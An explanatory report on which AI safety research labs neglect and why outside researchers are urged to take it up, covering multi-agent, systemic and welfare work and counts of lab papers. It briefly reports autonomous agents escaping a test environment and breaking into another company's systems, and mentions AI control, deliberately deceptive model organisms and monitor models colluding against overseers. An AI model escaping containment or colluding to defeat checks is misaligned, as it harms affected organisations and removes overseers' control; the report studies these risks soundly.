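# Safety research that AI companies neglect: multi-agent, societal and AI welfare work urged on outside researchers

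## Why some safety research is left to people outside the labs

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, accidents or the way AI changes society. Much of the best-known work comes from the companies that build the most capable models. Since about 2020, researchers, foundations and governments have urged people outside those companies to work on problems that the companies have little commercial reason to study. They have repeatedly recommended four areas: harms that arise when many AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) interact, AI's effects on institutions and infrastructure, the possible welfare of AI systems, and AI tools that help people reason.

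### Labs and outsiders

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treated Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the leaders because they had carried out the largest publicly known training runs, were among the most cited companies in AI research and seemed to have the best chatbots. Meta and Microsoft would have met some of these criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a wider group of twelve companies that publish policies for severe risks, including Amazon, xAI and the Korean firm Naver.

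Outside researchers are everyone else who does safety work, whether in universities, nonprofits and government bodies or on their own. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They included staff of the three leading labs, academics from Oxford, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, and people from nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and from the British, Korean and Japanese government AI safety institutes.

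Outside researchers lack the models, money and data that the labs have. Delaney and colleagues noted that labs often have stronger models than the ones they have released, so an outsider may be studying a system that the lab has already surpassed. Nearly all outsiders are unable to afford to train a rival model, because the computing alone costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Usage data may be the hardest to do without. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) listed what only the companies hold: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data that shape a model's behaviour in later training, and internal test results. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier needs those usage logs.

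Developers decide how much access outside researchers get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it is often limited to "black-box" use, in which researchers can send a model questions and read its answers but can't see the computation in between. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho described the terms of the only external investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

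A lack of access hinders outside researchers more on some questions than on others. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits while varying the auditor's access, data and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's inner layers when auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, but that access was decisive for catching a developer who substituted a false response for the model's real one. Outsiders therefore do well to pick problems they can study through the public interface, which include some of the neglected ones, such as how several companies' agents bargain with one another.

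Outsiders also have advantages that labs lack, above all independence. Strauss and colleagues argued that the people best placed to see the risks of a product in use have economic and reputational reasons to play them down. Outsiders have no product to protect, but many depend on the labs for access to models, so their independence is partial. They can also compare rival products, which is harder for labs to do together because of trade secrets, the difficulty of coordinating and perhaps competition law. Outsiders come from more fields as well. Past participants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, an online course from a nonprofit that supports research on multi-agent problems, include an economics PhD student, a freelance journalist and a software engineer.

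### The incentive argument

The usual explanation for why a lab leaves a safety problem alone concerns what the company stands to gain from working on it. Delaney and colleagues distinguished three benefits a company can expect from safety research: it can protect the company's reputation, which helps to win customers and staff; it can help the company comply with current or expected regulation; or it can make the product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. The three labs published more on better use of human feedback than on any other topic.

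A safety project must also compete for computing power inside the company, because a chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers or train a new model at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this competition. It starts from a scenario in which a lab gives 50 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. The shares are assumptions, but the competition is real. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and stated that demand had historically exceeded capacity.

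A lab choosing between projects will tend to fund those that benefit the lab first. A project that does nothing for its reputation, compliance or product depends only on the conscience of staff and managers, however much good it might do. The lab would pay the whole cost, while most of the benefit would go to the public and to competitors. Society therefore gets less of this work than would be worth funding.

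The labs' risk policies fit the pattern. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s table of twelve frameworks, biological weapons and cyberattacks appear under nearly every company, but no entry lists harm from interactions between different companies' agents, or harm to AI systems. This is only weak evidence that the labs neglect research on these topics, because a risk policy is much narrower than a research programme.

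The argument does not hold in every case. Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis, though they acknowledged that a wish to reduce large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of all three labs. As a counterexample, they cited Anthropic researchers' pioneering work on "model organisms", simple models deliberately made deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them. The researchers did this work even though it can alarm the public, invite regulation and create legal liability.

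### The four areas

Multi-agent safety is the study of harms that arise from interactions between AI agents, especially agents with different principals (the people or organisations they act for). The outcome can be bad even when every agent works as its designer intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms reacted to one another in ways that helped to knock roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market briefly. A closely related field, cooperative AI, studies how to help AI systems and their users cooperate when their interests partly conflict. Labs have mixed incentives to work on these problems. Delaney and colleagues observed that when several companies' systems cause harm together, it is unclear whom to blame, which weakens the reputational motive and makes rules hard to write. But customers want agents that deal well with other agents, which gives labs a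 reason to do some of this work.

Systemic AI safety tries to reduce risk by protecting the institutions, infrastructure and markets in which people use AI. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a guide for grant applicants from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses misinformation to explain the idea. A model-focused project would train a model to make fewer false statements, while a systemic project would look for ways to build trust in legitimate digital content even while AI output remains unreliable. A lab can sell a more truthful model, but it cannot as easily charge for a benefit that also reaches people who never use its product. Demand for systemic work has grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a separate pillar because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough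 alone.

AI welfare research studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and what people should do if they might. A researcher might test whether a model that reports disliking a task also avoids it when given a choice, and then consider whether either result is evidence that the model feels anything. Judged on the three payoffs alone, this looks like the work companies have the least reason to do, because the answer does little to improve the product and a positive one could make the business more expensive to run.

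AI tools for human reasoning are meant to improve how people weigh evidence, make forecasts and settle disagreements. They bear on collective epistemics, which is how well a society forms accurate shared beliefs. For example, a program could trace each factual claim in a policy paper to its original source and flag the claims that have none. The incentive argument is weakest here, because accurate answers sell. It is stronger for tools that slow users down or contradict them. Strauss and colleagues argued that commercial competition favours engaging products over wider social effects. They also argued that alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, has overlooked side effects such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

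### What one more researcher adds

Even if the labs underfund an area, that does not by itself show that an outsider's effort would count for more there than elsewhere. That depends on the work's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a lab would have built the same safeguard three months later, the outsider's work makes it available three months earlier.

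Funders and career advisers often estimate this with three factors, importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, turns them into quantities. Importance, or scale, is the good that would come of solving the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person increases the total effort, so it is high where few people are at work. Multiplied together, the intermediate units cancel:

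good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

Neglectedness matters because work on a problem has diminishing returns. The first people to work on it take the best opportunities, leaving less for those who come later. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress.

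An example shows how much a new researcher's contribution can depend on the number of people already working on a problem. Suppose two problems are each worth 1,000 points to solve, and doubling the effort on either one would solve a tenth of it, a gain of 100 points. One has 500 researchers and the other has 10. A newcomer to the first problem increases the effort by 0.2 per cent and adds about 0.2 points. On the second, the same person increases the effort by 10 per cent and adds about 10 points, fifty times as much.

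### Reasons an area may be empty

That fifty-fold advantage depends on the two problems differing only in how many people work on them, which is rare in practice. Researchers may have avoided an area because it matters less, or because nobody knows how to make progress in it. If the less crowded problem were a tenth as important, and doubling the effort solved 2 per cent of it instead of 10, the newcomer's contribution would fall from 10 points to 0.2, the same as on the crowded problem.

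80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. The incentive argument is best understood as supplying such a reason. If a lab skips a problem because nobody could blame the lab for it, the lab's absence is not evidence of whether the problem is important or soluble. But this explains only the labs' neglect. Universities have different incentives and have left some of the same gaps. Strauss and colleagues found that high-stakes topics in the use of AI, such as medicine and misinformation, made up 4 per cent of company papers and only 6 per cent of academic ones. Commercial motives cannot explain the universities' figure, but lack of data and the difficulty of the subject may each explain part of it.

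Other critics question whether one more researcher achieves more in a neglected area. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay from the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee a greater impact where fewer people work. Returns can fall in two areas and still be higher in the more crowded one. A longer essay, *Against neglectedness*, adds that work on some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yields almost nothing until it is finished, so the hundredth researcher may contribute as much as the first. It also argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so a person's fit with a subject can matter more than how many others already work on it.

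Its point about groundwork is the most relevant to a young field. The first researchers may spend years working out which questions are worth asking, and joining can become more valuable as they make progress. Multi-agent safety seems to be such a field, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes practices for managing multi-agent systems as a matter of ongoing research. The formula assumes that earlier researchers add more, so it may overrate the tenth person to join such a field and underrate the fiftieth.

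A further difficulty, probably the most serious for anyone choosing a research career, is that research takes years and labs can change their priorities faster than that. 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now, but says it has no general method for doing so. If labs later put 490 people on the empty problem in its original form, worth 1,000 points, and would have done so anyway, the total is 501 people with the newcomer and 500 without. The newcomer's lasting contribution falls from 10 points to about 0.2, plus the value of having some results early.

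Delaney and colleagues expected such shifts. In 2024 they found no company papers on control, meaning safeguards to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developer. They predicted that labs would be more likely to work on control if outsiders showed it was promising. They thought multi-agent safety would also become more relevant to labs, though the problem of assigning blame might remain. Labs began working in several of the neglected areas in 2025 and 2026.

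When a lab starts working on a problem, how much this reduces the value of earlier outside work depends on why the lab started. If it would have done so anyway, the outsiders gained some time. If their results persuaded the lab that the problem was real and that progress was possible, then part of the lab's later work counts toward their counterfactual impact, and 0.2 points is far too low.

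## 2020 to 2023: the first calls for multi-agent and systemic safety research

The push for research on many interacting AI systems began in 2020 with three research agendas and a post that rated research areas by how neglected they were. All four were written for AI researchers in general, including those at the labs. They only partly expressed the idea that outsiders should take up what companies leave undone, mostly through the post's ratings.

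### From one AI system to many

Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal wanted technical research to help prevent human extinction, a goal they called existential safety. Their 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated the use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of people, then the number of AI systems, involved. In single/single delegation, one person or unified institution gives a task to one system. A person directing several systems is a single/multi case, and a committee sharing control of one system is multi/single. Multi/multi delegation involves many people and many systems, as in a market where every trader has an algorithm. Twelve of the agenda's 29 research directions concerned single/single delegation, and four concerned multi/multi.

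Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger argued that this case would not last. Once one person can delegate to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce its abilities. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after someone learns to direct one powerful system, there will probably be many systems and many people with a stake in them.

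Critch and Krueger acknowledged that people might manage with ordinary diplomacy, without technical solutions prepared in advance. As evidence, they noted that countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, and that a community with no formal hierarchy governs the internet's basic protocols. Their counterexamples were the flash crash of 2010 and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. They did not claim to know which precedents were the better guide, but they thought it wise to work out solutions before an unstable world needs them. They also declined to say which of the 29 directions deserved priority.

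### Critch's ratings

Five months later, Critch (2020) ranked ten existing fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scoring each out of ten for how much new contributions would help existential safety and for how neglected it was. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and had formed them with almost no deference to other researchers.

Critch judged a field's neglect by comparing its technical progress with the progress that seemed necessary, so a busy field could still count as neglected. This meaning was unusual; in the 80,000 Hours formula, neglect depends on how much effort a problem already receives.

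| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
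| Side-effect minimisation | Keeping systems from causing unintended harm | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents that affect one another | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
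| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch favoured accountability, interpretability and computational social choice, which were both very helpful and substantially neglected. His reasons were as much political as technical. Society will make demands of AI companies, such as that their products be fair, and a company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away rather than one. Researchers who develop these methods early make it easier for governments to insist on them.

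There was very little technical work on accountability. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need certification to develop synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety procedures and must submit to outside audits. An AI company could build something just as dangerous in private under its own rules. Computational social choice mattered because society might need algorithms to govern other algorithms after alignment succeeded. If everyone had capable AI systems that did as they were told, events could move too fast for people to supervise.

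Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, objected in the comments that much of this needed no research. Regulators already require such companies to document their development process, and they can audit the records and keep a product off the market. They could apply the same rules to AI companies immediately. The objection is good where documentation is enough, but it doesn't address how an auditor would judge a system that its own developers do not understand.

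Agent foundations had the highest neglect score. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress came from the small staff of one nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An example showed why the theory might matter. Suppose AI systems make a million consequential decisions, each with the same independent probability *p* of being safe. For a 55 per cent chance that all of them are safe, *p*^1,000,000 must equal 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994, which allows about six unsafe decisions in ten million. Critch still scored the field's helpfulness at only 3, because a better theory of decisions could also help people who wanted to manipulate the public.

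Critch based the lowest scores on commercial incentives. Companies would pay for robustness and preference learning anyway, because they need reliable products that give customers what they want, and Critch expected further progress in these areas mainly to bring powerful systems to market sooner. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored only 2 for a similar reason, since Critch thought it would most likely help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Critch made a partial exception for methods that help separately trained agents cooperate in competitive settings, but warned that machines might learn to cooperate in ways that harm people. The post helped to start the call for multi-agent safety research, but it did not recommend work on multi-agent AI in general.

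### Cooperation and conflict

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, were more hopeful about research on interacting agents. They proposed a field that would use AI research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, and they divided the necessary skills into four groups, which they illustrated with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding.** A car must judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
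- **Communication.** It must interpret a police officer's wave, or warn the cars behind it about debris.
- **Commitment.** A driver may let another car cut across only if that car will keep moving and not stay in the lane.
- **Institutions.** Drivers as a group may need rules or prices, such as a congestion charge, to avoid a jam that each of them helps to cause.

The same skills matter between countries. In a pandemic, they would gain from pooling medical supplies, but each is under pressure to keep its own once the crisis starts. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more research on such "mixed-motive" problems, in which interests partly conflict, to complement work on agents that share a goal. Trust, deception and broken promises become important only when interests conflict.

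*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focused on how cooperation fails. The Center is a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. It regarded conflict, especially threats made by powerful AI agents or people using them, as among the most "important, tractable, and neglected" sources of that risk. Clifton drew on game theory and international relations to ask why capable agents might fight even when a settlement would leave both better off.

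A standard answer is that they cannot commit to keeping a deal. Suppose two states dispute long-run control of territory worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by going to war. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so war is worth 60 points to it. Both states would prefer a 65 to 35 split to war. But if the stronger state's chance of winning will drop to 30 per cent next year, war will then be worth only 20 points to it, and its rival could reopen the deal and offer little more than 20. Unless the rival can commit now to keeping the original split, the stronger state does better to attack. Clifton explains in the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda that this problem can arise even when both sides know all the facts and can divide what they are fighting over.

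AI agents might be able to make more credible commitments than states can, which would help them cooperate. But credible commitments also make threats more effective, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that some cooperative skills are close to coercive ones. Progress in the field could therefore do harm as well as good.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors, seven of whom gave DeepMind, later Google DeepMind, as an affiliation. Lab employees thus helped to define the field, which is evidence against the view that the labs ignored multi-agent problems until outsiders took them up. Their authorship doesn't show that DeepMind would fund the work on a large scale, since writing a research agenda takes only some staff time. Dafoe and colleagues asked the whole field to add cooperation to a list of goals that already included safety, fairness and robustness, rather than asking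 outsiders to fill a gap left by the labs.

### Whether alignment should come first

Critch's most disputed claim was that alignment research, in its usual single/single form, did little for existential safety and might harm it by speeding up the release of powerful systems. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the usual priority, arguing that AI systems are less likely to pursue ends nobody wants if developers can better control what those systems are trying to do. He also thought that progress on aligning one system could extend to many in ordinary ways. Firms and governments could use the same techniques to make AI serve an organisation, and AI systems acting for individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions would still need reform, but thought computer scientists were not obviously the best people to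 do it.

Another commenter, Nisan, pointed out that research on groups might depend on alignment, because an AI that helps two people draft a contract within limits set by a third must first be able to do what each person wants. Vanessa Kosoy said the right priority depended on how quickly each kind of work would advance by default, how hard each was, and whether one had to be done before the other. Kosoy was not persuaded that Critch had settled these questions.

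Critch replied that giving everyone a powerful and obedient assistant would not automatically make society safer and could intensify existing conflicts, as better weapons do in the hands of obedient soldiers. Critch wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, with conduct that other people could inspect and recognise as fair. Critch estimated that the largest share of the extinction risk came from problems other than individual systems departing from their users' or creators' goals.

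A follow-up post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), offered stories of how this could happen. In one of them, automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from people, and competition keeps each of them producing as the environment becomes unliveable. No single person or machine causes the disaster. Critch argued that competitive pressure would make the companies carry on until their shareholders died, even if their AI served those shareholders. That is plausible when stopping alone means ruin, but the shareholders would also have capable AI to help them negotiate a halt. The story is therefore incomplete without a reason for those negotiations to fail, and Clifton's agenda studies such reasons.

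The two sides also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Christiano suggested that a company might weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case safety research would make the released product more reliable. Critch thought companies mostly waited for a fixed level of reliability, so the same research would only make them release sooner. Neither had data on how companies made these decisions.

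Further down the comments, Sammy Martin, who was researching learning agents and voting, asked why people should put all their hopes on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano said he wasn't recommending that, and that he was puzzled that Critch thought the alternative much more important *before* considering how neglected it was. Someone choosing what to work on could therefore agree with Christiano about alignment and still conclude that the next researcher would do more good on multi-agent problems.

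### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Cooperative AI soon attracted funding. In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations.

The planned board had five members: Allan Dafoe, the cooperative AI agenda's lead author; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and Ruairi Donnelly. Dafoe later joined DeepMind. He remained chair until May 2025, and Amodei left the board that March, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts for 2024. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind and Clifton, by then a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, also became trustees. The foundation has paid for work mostly outside the labs but has drawn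 some of its leadership from them, which gives it a way to bring results to the labs' attention but makes it less independent.

The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The Swiss donor gave the lab another $3 million directly. A second early grant, announced as $200,000, paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join a new Oxford group that studied how agents learn in one another's presence.

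Spending then rose slowly. The foundation's grant list has two projects that began in 2021, none in 2022 and five in 2023. These seven grants totalled roughly $1.6 million, about a tenth of the original commitment. One supported a 2023 contest in which 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Another provided $450,000 for tests of how language models negotiate and deceive, an early sign that the field was moving from simple game-playing agents to the kind of AI the labs were selling.

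The foundation judges proposals by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and defines the last by asking whether the work is "likely to be done anyway". It gives low priority to problems that several groups are already racing to solve. It also looks for work that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion, to address the danger that Dafoe and colleagues had described. In 2025 it published a much longer account of multi-agent risks.

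### Systemic safety and sociotechnical evaluation

Meanwhile, other researchers were widening the idea of safety from the AI system to its surroundings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed four research problems for machine learning. Three concerned the model itself: withstanding unusual or hostile inputs, detecting hazards, and steering the model's behaviour. The fourth, called systemic safety, was reducing the hazards of deployment. A well-behaved model can still contribute to a disaster if thieves steal it or the officials in charge of it misjudge a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggested using machine learning to strengthen computer security and to help leaders forecast events and make decisions. The British and Canadian governments later funded research under the name systemic safety.

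Lab employees took part here too. Nicholas Carlini was at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI, while Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt worked at Berkeley. They wrote for academics, and Hendrycks explained in a follow-up post that many academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post rated research problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. AI systems that do original moral philosophy received the top score for neglectedness, because nobody was working on them, but the lowest for tractability.

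By 2023 researchers were also applying the wider view of safety to the testing of chatbots and image generators. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a three-layer framework in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The capability layer covers what a system produces when testers examine it alone, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. An evaluator studying misinformation would check, in the same order, whether a model writes false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether widespread use makes people trust reliable news less.

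Weidinger and colleagues reviewed existing safety tests and found that most examined capabilities and few examined the other two layers. A developer can run a capability test in an afternoon on its own computers, but a study of public trust may need thousands of participants, several years and data from more than one company.

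## 2024: counting what the AI companies publish on safety

Until 2024, claims about which safety problems the labs neglected rested mainly on judgement, as Critch's scores did. In September of that year, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to measure neglect by counting the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work the labs would do anyway, and fund approaches the labs weren't trying.

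### Eighty papers in eleven categories

The count covered technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It was limited to papers from between January 2022 and July 2024 that appeared on one of the three labs' websites or had a first author who listed one of the labs as an affiliation. Delaney and colleagues went through the websites by hand and ran an automated search for preprints with safety terms in their titles. They assigned each paper to the single category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

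Their first version had 61 papers and the corrected one has 80.

| Category | Aim of the research | First version | Corrected version | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on better judgements of their answers | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 17 | 19 | 24% |
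| Robustness | Keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a model's pursuit of power | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Finding safer alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | 2 | 3% |
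| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Building models that misbehave in order to study the fault | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limiting the damage a disobedient model can do | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability together made up 63 per cent of the papers. The incentive argument explains the work on human feedback, which also improves the product. It explains interpretability less well, because most customers never see the results. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain its interest better than commercial incentives.

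The table has a row for only one of the four areas that outsiders have most often been urged to study, multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out systemic safety, and they had no category for AI welfare or for tools that help people reason, so their count can't show whether the labs neglected those three areas.

### What the labs stood to gain

Labs keep some of their research private. Publishing a defence against attacks on a model, for example, could help the attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore also judged each category by the incentives of reputation, regulation and usefulness.

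Because blame is hard to assign, reputation and regulation gave companies less incentive to work on multi-agent safety, but Delaney and colleagues expected the work to become more useful to companies as they deployed more agents. This commercial incentive is much stronger for some multi-agent dangers than for others. People will pay for a self-driving car that avoids collisions with other self-driving cars. But simple pricing algorithms at petrol stations already seem to have colluded to keep prices up, and because station owners gain from that, a lab that sells pricing agents has little commercial reason to stop it.

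Labs have a reason to study collusion between the models they run. Several safety proposals use one model to check another's work, and the check fails if the two cooperate against the people in charge. It is also clear who is to blame when one company owns both models. An outsider looking for neglected work would do better to study agents from different companies.

Competition law may be less of an obstacle to joint tests of those agents than it seems. Delaney and colleagues noted that the law often lets firms cooperate when the public benefits, for example to set standards. They also noted that several leading labs already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for cooperation on safety.

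### How much a zero can show

If the 80 papers were a random sample of the labs' safety research, and a share *p* of that research concerned multi-agent safety, the chance of finding no such paper would be (1 − *p*)^80. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.7 per cent, or about three papers in 80, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the true share. With the 61 papers of the first version, the bound is 4.8 per cent.

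But Delaney and colleagues were trying to find every relevant paper rather than a sample, so the more serious worry is what their search missed. They acknowledged that their count of zero understated the labs' work. DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing whether agents cooperate, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Papers from this work were left out if the first author worked elsewhere, if DeepMind's website didn't link to them, or if their titles, like "Melting Pot 2.0", lacked the search terms.

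They cited four works of this kind from 2022 and 2023. Adding them would give multi-agent safety 4.8 per cent of 84 papers, more than the upper bound from the sampling calculation, and would move it from joint last to fifth. This adjustment is generous, because some of the four might fail the first-author rule and a wider search would have found more papers in other categories too. Still, decisions about what to include could change the result more than chance. Unlearning had also scored zero in the first version, and the correction gave it two papers.

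The count of zero means only that the search found no paper mainly about multi-agent *safety* that the three labs had led or published. DeepMind's work on cooperation was relevant, but its multi-agent team did not describe itself in terms of safety or large-scale risk. A newcomer could build on that team's methods without assuming it had already asked the questions a safety researcher would.

The best-informed criticism of the data came from Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post that introduced the count to readers of the forum LessWrong. Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of the interpretability team's output in the period, and listed three absent papers plus two more that would qualify under a broad definition. He also thought the human feedback category was so wide that it included almost any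 paper about aligning a model after its initial training.

Delaney replied that neither search had found most of those papers, and declined to add them because correcting the count for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent. That was reasonable, and the omissions make little difference to the overall results. With all five papers included, interpretability would rise from 24 to 28 per cent and remain in second place. But a search that can miss half the work of a well-known team is much less reliable for small categories, where two or three papers change the ranking.

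Stein-Perlman's more basic objection was that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality. One important result can be worth more than a dozen minor ones, and labs also release useful material other than papers, such as code. Another commenter took the small total as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading labs. That may be true, but Delaney and colleagues did not count outside papers.

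### Research on AI in use

Strauss and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 and extended it to the effects of AI products after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) published from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from the three leading labs, as well as Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. Their main source, the open research database OpenAlex, had no Anthropic papers, so they added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and from the earlier count.

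A language model then identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. When credit for each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, this research made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

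Strauss and colleagues next searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-stakes uses and harms. After again dividing the credit, they found such terms in 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers. These are the 4 and 6 per cent figures that cast doubt on a purely commercial explanation of the gap. They are shares of all generative AI research, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in the 2024 count, which covered only safety papers.

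Overall, the universities published about 2.3 papers for each company paper, but the ratio varied by topic. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. The counts were 53 and 8 on misinformation, and 53 and 9 on medical settings. The accuracy and misinformation counts roughly fit the incentive argument, since a false answer annoys a paying customer, while the harm from a convincing lie that a customer spreads on purpose falls mostly on other people. The medical counts fit less well, because hospitals are customers too.

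The universities published 16 papers on behavioural risks, such as persuasion and sycophancy, and the companies published 6, close to the usual ratio. None of these papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families were already suing a chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

The keyword method makes all these numbers approximate. The medical terms Strauss and colleagues list are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about patients or diagnosis could be missed. The terms for misinformation include spam and phishing, which many readers would call fraud. But only a very large error could close a gap of 53 to 8. Other results also point to a shortage of research on products in use. Only four papers in the dataset addressed how companies moderate and filter their products' output. Language models classified only about 15 to 35 per cent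 of the papers on testing as dealing substantively with AI after release.

Strauss and colleagues blamed much of this on commercial incentives, but also on the influence of people concerned about existential risk. They argued that this concern draws attention to what a model might someday do by itself and away from what companies are already doing with it. If they are right, researchers' beliefs partly determine what a lab neglects. Delaney and colleagues had left such beliefs out of their analysis, which weakened their forecast.

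### Testing the forecast

Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design, and they didn't expect the labs to become much more interested in these categories. They warned that progress might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society. In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest appealed directly to governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

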